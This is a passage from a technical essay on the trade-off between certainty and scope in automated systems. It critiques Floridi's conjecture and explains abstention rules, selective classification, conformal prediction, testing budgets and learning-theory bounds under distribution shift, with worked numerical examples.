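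One remedy is to let Spec assign a set of acceptable outputs. If any fourteen lines with the right metre and rhymes are acceptable, a program that prints the same sonnet every time has a certainty of 1. If the poem must also be good, C depends on whose taste is the standard. Without an agreed standard, C is undefined, whereas the conjecture predicts that it is low for generative AI.

### Could the conjecture be repaired?

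The best reply to the disproof is that Floridi limited his claim to "sufficiently expressive" mechanisms, and calculators and lookup tables do not qualify. Immediato anticipated this reply and argued that a definition excluding such simple finite mechanisms would also exclude the symbolic devices that motivated the conjecture. The corollary about perfectly certain mechanisms would then lose its natural examples.

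Excluding perfect machines would not be enough to save the conjecture. If prefix complexity is measured in bits, the conjecture also requires every remaining mechanism to fail on its hardest input more than half the time. A definition chosen to guarantee this would assume much of what the conjecture was meant to establish. A definition based on computing power might be less circular. For example, Rice's theorem implies that no mechanism can correctly answer certain kinds of question about every computer program. But the theorem applies to an infinite set of inputs and does not provide the constant *k* or the hyperbola.

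One could instead limit the size of the mechanism's program, since real computers cannot hold unlimited lookup tables. Suppose the inputs are all strings of 20 bits and each answer is yes or no. There are then 1,048,576 inputs and 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible specifications. Fewer than 2<sup>1,000,001</sup> programs have a million bits or less, so at most one specification in 2<sup>48,575</sup> can have a program of that size that is always right.

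This limit is real, but Floridi's inequality still fails. A program that replies "received" to every message, under a specification that requires exactly that, is tiny and has a certainty of 1. The set of messages can be arbitrarily irregular, so the program's scope has no upper limit. Counting a mechanism as certain only if someone has proved it correct does not repair the inequality either, because the proof for this program would be about one line long.

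Either repair would therefore need a new measure of scope as well. One candidate is the complexity of the rule that links inputs to outputs, meaning the length of the shortest program that gives the correct output for every input. By this measure, the "received" program has almost no scope. If programs may have at most *n* bits, a perfect one cannot have a scope above *n*, because it is itself a program for the rule. But this follows almost directly from the definitions, and the limit rises whenever engineers add memory. The limit also has little bearing on how many inputs a system accepts, since the circuit that adds 64-bit numbers accepts a huge number of inputs but follows a short rule.

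Messina has promised a version based on Claude Shannon's theory of information. Shannon's measure, entropy, is roughly the average number of bits needed to identify which of several possibilities occurred. If all 100-character messages of lower-case letters and spaces are equally likely, their entropy is about 475 bits. For the list of 1,000 random messages, it is about 10 bits. Unlike K, entropy therefore ranks the broad set above the narrow one.

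*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) points out, however, that entropy is undefined without a probability distribution, and it uses Kolmogorov complexity partly for this reason. Somebody would have to decide how often each input occurs, which Intel and IBM disagreed about in the case of the Pentium. If nearly all users typed the same question, a chatbot that accepted any text would still have an input entropy close to zero.

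Changing how scope is measured would not by itself make the inequality true. If all pairs of 64-bit numbers are equally likely, the inputs to the adding circuit have an entropy of 128 bits. The circuit's certainty is 1, so the product is at least 128. Rescaling scope to lie between 0 and 1, for example as S/(1 + S), does not help either. Scope can then be arbitrarily close to 1, so the product for a perfect lookup table can exceed any fixed *k* below 1.

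A repaired conjecture would have to either restrict the tasks and redefine scope, or cover only some mechanisms. Covering only some mechanisms would fit Floridi's suspicion that the trade-off is only a regularity among systems that people build. But testing for such a regularity requires measuring both certainty and scope, which cannot be done with K.

### A verified core

Floridi draws on the conjecture to favour hybrid systems, in which a verified core handles what must be right and a generative system around it handles more varied situations. This can be good engineering even though the inequality is false. How much assurance the whole system gains depends on how the two parts are connected.

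If a chatbot passes its arithmetic to a provably correct calculator, the proof covers the calculation but not the chatbot's interpretation of the question. Suppose a shopkeeper asks how many eggs are left from 12 boxes of 8 after 5 have broken. If the chatbot sends the calculator 12 × 8 + 5 instead of 12 × 8 − 5, the calculator correctly returns 101, but the shopkeeper gets the wrong answer.

The core can instead check what the generative system produces. A language model asked for the prime factors of 8,051 might propose 83 and 97. A verified program can multiply them, confirm that both are prime, and pass the answer on. It would reject 81 and 99, whose product is 8,019. The user then has proof-level certainty about every answer that gets through, but some questions may go unanswered, which lowers coverage. This arrangement also needs a specification that the core can check, and some tasks,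 such as writing a good sonnet, don't have one.

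## Statistical guarantees: answering less often or less precisely

A system with no specification to check its answers against can still withhold its lowest-confidence answers, or replace a single answer with a range or a list. Withholding answers lowers coverage, while giving a range or a list makes answers less precise. Statisticians have proved how much certainty either step can add. In most of their theorems, certainty means a bound on the error rate, averaged over inputs from one distribution.

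### When to abstain

The usual rule for abstaining is Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who analysed the exchange between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and an abstention costs *d*, a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when 1 − *p* ≤ *d*, which is the same as

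*p* ≥ 1 − *d*

A hospital that thinks one misread X-ray is as bad as 20 referrals to a radiologist has *d* = 0.05, so its program should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. This matches the earlier threshold for belief, W/(R + W), because compared with abstaining, a right answer gains R = *d* and a wrong one loses W = 1 − *d*.

Chow's rule also gives the lowest selective risk possible at its level of coverage. Suppose a system answers a question on which it has a 70% chance of being right and declines one on which it has a 90% chance. Answering the second question instead of the first leaves coverage unchanged and reduces expected errors by 0.2. Chow's rule already answers the questions the system is most likely to get right, so no such swap can improve it.

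For example, a system might take a test of 1,000 questions and have a 99% chance of being right on each of 500, a 90% chance on each of another 300, and a 60% chance on each of the last 200.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost at *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 easiest | 50% | 5 | 1% | 105 |
| The 800 easiest | 80% | 35 | 4.4% | **75** |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 115 | 11.5% | 115 |

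At *d* = 0.2, the rule is to answer when *p* is at least 80%. This means answering 800 questions, which gives the lowest total loss in the last column. Each further cut in the error rate requires giving up more right answers per error avoided. Declining the 200 hardest questions gives up 120 right answers to avoid 80 errors, or 1.5 right answers per error. Declining the next 300 gives up 270 to avoid 30, or nine per error.

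These gains depend on the system being more confident on questions it is more likely to answer correctly. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it is in effect declining at random, and the questions it still answers are as hard on average as the ones it drops. The risk–coverage curve is then flat at a selective risk of 11.5%. If the system is most confident on the questions it answers worst, selective risk rises as coverage falls, and the first 200 questions it answers have an error rate of 40%.

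Some common scores hide this difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random lowers the share of all questions answered wrongly without improving any decision. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, and the second 8%. But the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers, so they compare systems at equal coverage. Systems can also be scored by the area under the curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. In the example this is about 0.03 when confidence ranks the questions correctly and 0.115 when confidence is unrelated to correctness.

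Chow's rule requires the true probability of being right on each input, but real systems can only estimate it. Sarkar and colleagues note that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the largest one is the best score for deciding whether to answer. Calibration alone is not enough. A constant 88.5% confidence on the questions in the example is calibrated, like the daily forecast of a 30% chance of rain, but it gives a flat curve. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a program is overconfident about pneumonia but not about fractures, a higher threshold for pneumonia can compensate.

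### When zero error is possible

In the example, even the easiest questions have a 1% risk of error, so no threshold can remove all errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked when a system can guarantee zero error and still answer some inputs. They assumed that an unknown rule from a known class of candidates gives the correct label for every input.

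Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples. It answers a new input if all the remaining rules agree and abstains otherwise. The true rule is always among those that remain, so no answer can be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other strategy with guaranteed zero error has higher coverage, because when two remaining rules disagree, either might be the true one and any answer could be wrong.

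For a class of N rules and *m* training examples, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

With 100 candidate rules and δ = 0.05, this gives coverage of at least 92.8% after 1,000 examples and 99.3% after 10,000. The answers are certain to be correct, and less coverage is lost as the data grow.

If the class of rules is infinite, coverage can fall to zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and a straight line between the arcs separates the two labels. The training points on one arc form the corners of a polygon, and every new point on that arc lies just outside the polygon. For each new point, some line fits all the training examples but puts that point on the wrong side, so the strategy must abstain on every new point, however many examples it has seen.

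In the same example, bounding the error rate is much easier than guaranteeing zero error. El-Yaniv and Wiener quote a standard theorem of learning theory which implies, with 95% confidence, that any line fitting 10,000 examples misclassifies fewer than 0.7% of new points, even when it answers on all of them. To guarantee zero error, the system would have to abstain on every point.

The arcs are a worst case. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that if the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the zero-error strategy can achieve useful coverage given enough data. Real data are usually noisy. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, so no rule is always right. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv therefore aim only to match the best rule in the class while abstaining on a region that shrinks as the training data grow. Their strategy is hard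 to compute exactly, so they tested an approximation.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Engineers seldom know a class of rules that contains the true one. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) starts instead from a trained neural network and a measure of its confidence. The user chooses a target error rate, and the paper's procedure finds a confidence threshold that meets it with high probability.

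The procedure needs a set of labelled examples that the network has not trained on. It sorts them by the network's confidence, tries a threshold in the middle, and counts the errors among the examples above it. From that count it calculates the highest plausible true error rate. If this rate is below the target, the procedure lowers the threshold so that the network answers more often; otherwise, it raises the threshold. Each trial halves the remaining range, so 5,000 examples need 13 trials. The procedure divides the permitted chance of failure among the trials, so by the union bound the guarantee holds for whichever threshold it chooses.

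Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. They required 99.9% confidence in each guarantee. With a 1% error target, the network answered 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. A 2% target raised coverage to 84.7%, and a 5% target raised it to 96%.

How much coverage a network must give up to reach a given error rate also depends on how it measures confidence. On ImageNet, a harder collection with a thousand categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two measures for the same network. The simpler one is the network's highest output value. The other runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and checks how much the output varies. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first measure and more than 20% with the second. Engineers can therefore improve the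 risk–coverage curve by choosing a better confidence measure, without changing any of the network's answers.

Some users instead set a minimum coverage and want the lowest selective risk that meets it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes this problem from maximising coverage under a limit on selective risk. A hospital whose radiologists can read only 40% of its images has a minimum coverage of 60%, because the program must answer the rest.

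### Conformal prediction

A system can also stay correct by giving a less precise answer. Conformal prediction does this by returning a set of possible answers. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who wants to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The simplest version, called split conformal prediction, has four steps:

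1. Train any model on part of the data.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of *n* held-out patients, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and find the one in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus *q*.

Here α is the permitted chance of missing the true value. With 99 held-out patients and α = 0.05, *q* is the 95th smallest error. If *q* is 8 mmHg and the model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 12 mmHg, the doctor tells the patient to expect a fall of 4 to 20 mmHg.

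The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the held-out patients and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 smallest. When it is, the range contains the true value, so the conformal coverage is at least 95%. If next year's patients differ from the held-out ones, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

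This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A poor model has large errors, so its ranges are wide, but they still contain the true value 95% of the time. In classification, the method scores how badly each label fits and keeps every label with a score at or below a cut-off.

Greater certainty requires wider ranges. If a model's errors follow a bell curve, a 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, a 99% range 2.58 and a 99.9% range 3.29. Greater certainty also requires more data. Step 3 gives a finite range only if there are at least 19 held-out patients for 95% certainty, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

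Conformal prediction bases the width of a range on past errors, so it avoids the overly narrow ranges that Yaniv and Foster's participants gave, but its answers may be too broad to be informative. In *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, Colombo (2026) tested four conformal methods on CIFAR-10 with a coverage target of 95%. Their prediction sets contained the correct label 93% to 95% of the time, but the average set included between 4.9 and 7.4 of the ten labels. Geifman and El-Yaniv's network was right about as often with a single label. The guarantees are nearly the same, but the better model's answers are much more precise.

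The 95% is an average over possible groups of held-out patients as well as over new patients, so an unlucky group can give ranges that are too narrow. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) bounds this effect. With a 95% target and 1,000 held-out patients, one can be 95% sure that the ranges will contain the true value for at least 91.1% of new patients. With 10,000, that figure rises to 93.8%.

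Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of error. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) describes a procedure in which the designer chooses a bounded measure of loss and a setting that changes the loss in one direction only. The procedure then adjusts the setting until the expected loss is at most α, again assuming exchangeability. For example, a program that outlines tumours could draw larger outlines until it misses no more than 5% of tumour tissue on average, but those outlines would include more healthy tissue.

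### Guarantees for each input

A system can meet its guarantee on average and still always fail for one group. Barber and colleagues imagine a clinic whose ranges are correct for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25. This can happen if 5% of patients are under 25 and the ranges are always correct for everyone else. Each patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people with exactly their own age, history and symptoms.

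Vovk proved, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, that no useful method can give this guarantee from finite data without assumptions about the population. When the outcome is a number, the ranges must be infinitely long. When it is one of a fixed list of labels, Vovk showed that a 95% guarantee requires the average set to contain at least 95% of the labels.

The proof compares two populations that are hard to tell apart from the data. Suppose a program sorts X-rays into ten diagnoses. The second population matches the first, except that images almost identical to one particular X-ray, which make up one in a million, always have diagnosis 7. A sample of 1,000 images has at least a 99.9% chance of containing none of these, so the program behaves almost identically in both populations. To meet its guarantee in the second, the program must include diagnosis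 7 in its set for that X-ray at least 95% of the time, so in the first it must do so at least 94.9% of the time. Making the altered images rarer brings this figure up to 95%. The same reasoning applies to the other nine diagnoses, so the set for that X-ray has at least 9.5 members on average.

A useless method achieves exactly this by listing all ten diagnoses 95% of the time and none the rest of the time, without looking at the image. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility result from the theory of statistical tests, which also studies when data can distinguish one population from another.

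The theorems apply only to inputs that have no chance of recurring exactly. Vovk notes that if an input does recur, a method can work from just the earlier cases with that same input. The amount of data this requires grows quickly with the number of possible inputs. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and a 95% guarantee for each set would need at least 19 held-out cases with those answers, or about 20 million cases in total.

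The second population in the proof is also peculiar, because almost identical X-rays seldom have unrelated diagnoses. Lei and Wasserman showed that if outcomes vary smoothly enough with the input, a method can get arbitrarily close to the desired conformal coverage for every input as data accumulate. The impossibility is therefore a fixed limit for methods that assume nothing about the population. Engineers can avoid it by assuming smoothness, but their guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

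Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, 95% conformal coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An ordinary 99.5% guarantee is enough to meet it. The ranges then miss the truth for at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss falls within one tenth of the population, that tenth has a miss rate of at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better when the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size.

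They regard this solution as unsatisfactory because the ranges must generally be extremely wide. The width depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow the same bell curve for everyone, moving from 95% to 99.5% makes the ranges 43% wider, which some users might accept. Protecting every group as small as 1% of the population requires an overall guarantee of 99.95%, which makes the ranges 78% wider than at 95%. At that level, split conformal prediction would also need at least 1,999 held-out cases. If a few patients respond very differently from the rest, the increase in width can be far larger.

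Colombo instead guarantees only that most inputs have reasonable conformal coverage. If the average miss rate is at most α, then for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have conformal coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. If average conformal coverage is 95%, at least half of all patients have 90% or more, and at least nine-tenths have 50% or more. This requires no assumption beyond the average guarantee, but it doesn't identify the patients who are worse off. Colombo also derived a stronger bound for systems whose conformal coverage varies little between inputs. With the variation he estimated on CIFAR-10, the minimum for nine-tenths of inputs rises from 50% to about 70%.

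### Guarantees for chosen groups

A guarantee for groups is much easier to achieve if the designer names the groups in advance. Vovk divides the held-out cases into categories, such as men and women, and calculates a separate cut-off for each. Every category then has its own 95% guarantee. But each category needs its own held-out cases, so a hospital with 50 categories must have at least 19 cases in each.

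Patients often belong to several groups at once, so Barber and colleagues calculate a cut-off for each sufficiently large group and give each patient the widest range among the groups that contain them. Whether these ranges are useful depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If each patient is described by five measurements and a group consists of everyone within some distance of a central point, the VC dimension is 6. Barber and colleagues showed that the ranges are close to the best of their kind when the VC dimension is small compared with the amount of data. When it is more than about twice the number of cases, the easy solution is again essentially the best available, even if the guarantee must cover only the groups in the collection.

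Breadth here means how rich the collection of groups is, and certainty means the conformal coverage within each group. The number of cases limits how much of both a method can offer without making its answers vague.

Recent methods try to handle overlapping groups more efficiently. Colombo describes an approach used by Gibbs and co-authors in 2025, which chooses a set of weighting functions and requires the weighted miss rate to match the target under each one. A function equal to 1 for women and 0 for men gives a guarantee for women, while one that rises gradually with age gives more weight to older patients. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) reports simulations with four overlapping groups. Two methods that could adjust separately for each combination of groups achieved accurate coverage in every group, and ordinary split conformal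 prediction did worse. Four groups have up to 16 combinations and ten have up to 1,024, so adjusting for each combination also needs much more data as groups are added.

Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, studied two ways to handle a patient who belongs to overlapping groups, such as someone who is over 60 and diabetic. One calculates an answer set for each group and reports every answer in either set. The other adjusts the final sets directly until they meet the requirement for every group. Both methods give exact guarantees. The direct method can give smaller sets, but neither is better in every case.

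Guaranteeing a maximum error rate for each group also reduces coverage in systems that can abstain. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a maximum error rate for language models answering multiple-choice questions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded this limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. With separate thresholds for topics and difficulty levels, it exceeded the limit in none of 500 trials for two models on a set of science questions, but the share of questions these models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a second, harder set, some models abstained on every question.

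### How much testing each situation needs

Salem and colleagues note that no violations in 500 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 0.6%. The automated car's three million miles came from the same calculation. If a system errs with probability *b* on each independent trial, the probability that it completes *m* trials without an error is (1 − *b*)<sup>*m*</sup>. For *b* = 1% and *m* = 300, this is 4.9%. About 300 error-free trials are therefore enough to claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If one error occurs, the same claim requires about 470 trials.

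The 300 trials support the claim only for the mix of inputs that the testers used. Suppose engineers want an automated car's error rate to be below 1% in each of 1,000 situations, such as fog at a roundabout or a cyclist at night. If success in one situation is no evidence about another, they need 300 trials in each, or 300,000 in total.

Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each situation separately. If the car's true error rate were 1% in each of the 1,000 situations, about 49 would still pass the test by luck. To be 95% sure that no situation with an error rate of 1% or more passes, the engineers must reduce each one's chance of passing by luck to one in 20,000. That takes 986 error-free trials per situation, or nearly a million in total.

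With a fixed testing budget, the bound on the error rate rises as the number of situations increases. If testers spread T error-free trials evenly over K situations, they can claim an error rate below roughly 3K/T in each, as long as each situation gets a reasonable number of trials. With 300,000 trials, the bound is 0.001% for one situation and 1% for 1,000. With 100,000 situations, each gets three trials, and the exact bound is 63%.

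This inverse relation resembles Floridi's hyperbola, but it limits what testers can claim about a system. The system itself may be far more reliable than they can show. Testers can move the limit by running more trials, or they can settle for a weaker claim. For example, if 300 error-free trials drawn from the normal mix of situations show that the average error rate is below 1%, then situations with an error rate above 10% make up less than a tenth of normal use, though testers can't tell from the trials which situations those are.

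Testers can also treat several situations as one if they have good reason to think the system handles them the same way. The design of the 64-bit adding circuit provides such a reason. But engineers testing a neural network that drives a car usually have to either assume that success in light fog is evidence of how it will perform in thick fog, or test both.

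## Theorems about inputs that differ from the training data

Testers who cannot try every situation need a reason to think that success on some inputs carries over to others. Theorems in learning theory provide such reasons. The simplest ones assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training examples.

### When nothing shifts

Suppose a program picks its rule for sorting X-rays from a list of N candidates (the hypothesis class), and one candidate is always right. The program picks any rule that fits all *n* training examples. A rule with an error rate above ε fits all of them with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−ε*n*</sup>. By the union bound, the chance that any rule this bad fits all the examples is at most N × e<sup>−ε*n*</sup>. Setting that chance equal to δ gives the PAC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's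 error rate is at most

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Certainty here is an average-case bound on the error rate, and breadth is the number of candidate rules the learner can choose from. With 1,000 candidates, about 1,000 examples guarantee an error rate below 1% with 95% probability (δ = 0.05). With a million candidates, the same guarantee takes about 1,700 examples, so considering 1,000 times as many rules requires only about 70% more examples.

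For an infinite class, the VC dimension replaces ln N, apart from a logarithmic factor. Rules that compare a weighted sum of *k* measurements with a threshold form a class of VC dimension *k* + 1, so the data needed grow roughly in proportion to *k*. If no candidate is perfect, the learner can only aim to come close to the best one. Lecture notes by Tian (2024) give the gap as a constant times √(VC dimension / *n*), so halving it takes four times as many examples.

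### Averaging over every task

A learner that rules out nothing in advance learns nothing from its data about inputs it hasn't seen. Suppose a medical form has three yes-or-no questions, giving eight possible sets of answers. There are 256 ways to label all eight sets "ill" or "well". After the learner has seen the correct labels for six sets, four of those ways remain possible. Each unseen set is "ill" in two of the four, so any prediction the learner makes about it is right half the time on average.

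*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a no-free-lunch theorem in which every learning algorithm has the same average error on unseen inputs if all assignments of labels are equally likely. With *k* possible labels, that error is (*k* − 1)/*k*. Breadth here means the range of tasks that one learner must handle. The PAC bound is consistent with this result, since for a class containing every possible assignment, it guarantees better accuracy than a coin toss only when there are more examples than possible inputs.

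The No Free Lunch theorem averages equally over every possible assignment of outputs to inputs, and almost all of these assignments are patternless. Tasks that people care about usually have patterns, such as patients with similar records tending to have similar illnesses. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) therefore argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how real problems are distributed, and that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from data with simple patterns. The theorem rules out learning without assumptions, but one set of assumptions may suit a very wide range of real tasks.

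### Bounds based on the distance between distributions

A PAC guarantee can still limit the error rate after a mild shift in the inputs. If the correct answers stay the same and no kind of input becomes more than five times as common, the error rate can grow at most fivefold, for example from 1% to 5%. The guarantee doesn't limit errors on inputs that the training distribution never produces.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that also covers such inputs. They call the training distribution the source and the distribution in use the target. For every rule in the hypothesis class,

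target error ≤ source error + ½D + λ

D is a divergence between the two distributions. The term ½D is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves.

The proof compares a rule, *h*, with that best joint rule. Wherever *h* is wrong on the target, either the joint rule is wrong too or the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree on the target is at most ½D higher than on the source, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. If a spam filter errs on 2% of office email, ½D between office and private email is 5%, and λ is 3%, the filter errs on at most 10% of private email.

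Engineers can estimate D from unlabelled messages, which they cannot do for the more common distance that compares the two distributions on every possible set of inputs. The estimate needs a lot of data, though. For a class of VC dimension 10 and 10,000 messages of each kind, the theorem allows 57 percentage points for sampling error. Reducing that to five points takes about two million messages of each kind.

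The bound can also become useless when D is tiny. In an example adapted from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), a surveyor inspects the 50 odd-numbered houses on a street numbered 1 to 100 and finds every cellar dry. The even-numbered houses back onto a river, and all their cellars flood. The surveyor considers only rules of the form "cellars flood below house number *t* and are dry from *t* onward".

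- The rule "no cellar floods" has a source error of zero.
- Two rules of this form disagree on an unbroken run of houses. Any run contains nearly equal numbers of odd and even houses, so ½D is only 2%.
- Moving *t* up the street corrects one even house for each odd house it gets wrong, so no rule has a combined error below 100%, and λ is 1.

The bound is therefore 0 + 2% + 100% = 102%, which gives no information because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The surveyor's rule is wrong about every even-numbered house.

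This example satisfies an assumption called covariate shift, under which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not. The surveyor has moved to other houses, but no house has changed from dry to flooded. A better learner would not help, because the surveyor's data would be identical if the even side were dry as well, so any prediction that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved more generally that, for any learner without target labels, covariate shift does not guarantee success when only D or only λ is small. Success is guaranteed if both are small, but the learner cannot check λ without target labels.

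*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) improved the bound by removing the source-error term. The method trains a rule that disagrees with each candidate in the class no more often than that candidate errs on the training data, plus a small allowance. If the best candidate errs on 5% of inputs and nothing has shifted, the older bound is 15% and the new one is about 10%. The λ term remains, so the new bound doesn't help the surveyor.

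### Reweighting familiar cases

Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee when new inputs come from a different distribution. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues restored the guarantee in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). They weighted each held-out case by how many times more common that kind of input is in deployment than in the held-out data.

Suppose a hospital has 100 held-out patients, 80 under 60 and 20 over 60, and wants to make predictions for a clinic where half the patients are over 60. Weighted conformal prediction gives each younger patient a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. It adds up the weights from the smallest prediction error to the largest, and the error at which the sum reaches 95% of the total sets the width of the predicted range. The total includes the new patient's weight, which the method assigns to an infinite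 error because the true one is unknown. If the weights are correct and the clinic differs from the hospital only in its mix of patients (covariate shift), the range for a new clinic patient contains the true value with at least 95% probability.

The method needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in use must also be possible in the held-out distribution. If the clinic also treats children and the hospital doesn't, a child's weight is infinite and the held-out errors give no information about children. Thin overlap can also make the range infinite. When the held-out weights add up to 100, this happens for any new patient with a weight above about 5.3, because that weight makes up more than 5% of the combined total. With 1,000 held-out patients, the limit rises to about 53.

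Even with good overlap, uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is commonly calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the hospital example this is 100² / 156.25, so the 100 patients give an effective sample size of only 64. Tibshirani and colleagues saw this effect in measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. With a 90% target, an artificial shift lowered ordinary conformal coverage to 82.2%, and correct weights brought it back to 90.8%. But the results varied more from trial to trial than they had without a shift, and the smaller effective sample fully explained the extra variation.

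In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) studied how far conformal coverage can fall short for the one held-out set an engineer has. In one example, a group makes up 0.05% of the training data but about 1% of the people the system is used on, so its weight is about 21. In bounds based on the largest weight, the held-out set counts as if it were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi's bound depends mainly on the average weight among the 5% of people the system is used on who have the highest weights, which is only 5.2. Some loss is unavoidable, because for any shift and any method of setting the cut-off, some distributions of errors make the typical deviation from the target grow with the square root of the average squared weight.

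Engineers usually have to estimate the weights, and then the exact guarantee no longer applies. When the two distributions overlap poorly, the estimates become unstable because a few cases can receive most of the weight. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) therefore caps the weights and offers a version that makes predictions only where the distributions overlap. The user sets the minimum share of inputs to answer, and the guarantee covers only the answered inputs. In tests on predicting molecular properties, KMM-CP cut the gap between actual and intended conformal coverage by more than half compared with existing methods.

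### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

If a system may abstain, it can have a guarantee even when the two distributions do not overlap. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of software trained on lung scans from before 2019, which had never seen COVID-19. Their framework is called PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the distribution in use Q. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and must meet two limits:

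- It may answer wrongly on only a small share of inputs from Q.
- It may abstain on only a small share of inputs from P.

A system that never answered would succeed if there were no limit on abstentions. The limit applies only to inputs that resemble the training data, because no fixed limit is possible for other inputs. If every input in use is unlike the training data, abstaining on all of them may be the only safe choice.

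The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary rule. It then searches the hypothesis class for a rival that agrees with this rule on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled inputs the system still answers. If it finds one, the system will abstain wherever the two disagree. The search repeats until no such rival remains. Few errors can then be left on the inputs the system answers, because if there were many, the true rule would itself count as a rival and the search would continue. Every rival agrees with the trained rule on the training examples, so the system abstains on none of them and on few other inputs like them.

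The unlabelled inputs help the algorithm choose where to abstain. Suppose the true rule labels blood readings "ill" only within one short interval, and every training example is "well". The interval could lie between any two neighbouring training readings, so to avoid errors everywhere, the algorithm would have to abstain nearly everywhere. If many of the unlabelled readings fall in one gap, it can abstain there and answer "well" elsewhere.

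For a class of VC dimension *d* with *n* examples from each distribution, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system abstains on at most a share ε* of familiar inputs and answers wrongly on at most 2ε* of new ones, where

ε* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*

With *d* = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples of each kind, these limits are 3.4% and 6.8%. With 10,000 of each, they are 29% and 57%. They shrink as √(*d*/*n*), more slowly than the ordinary PAC bound, which shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some classes, no learner can do better than the √(*d*/*n*) rate.

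The 6.8% is a share of all new inputs, so it is not the selective risk. If the system abstains on 90% of new inputs, up to 68% of the answers it does give could be wrong. How often the system abstains depends on the shift. If 70% of new inputs come from the old distribution and 30% from an unfamiliar one, the system abstains on at most 33.4% of all new inputs.

The guarantee also assumes that the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class. It doesn't on the surveyor's street, because no single house number separates flooded cellars from dry ones. Rejectron would find no alternative to "no cellar floods", so it would answer for every even-numbered house and be wrong each time.

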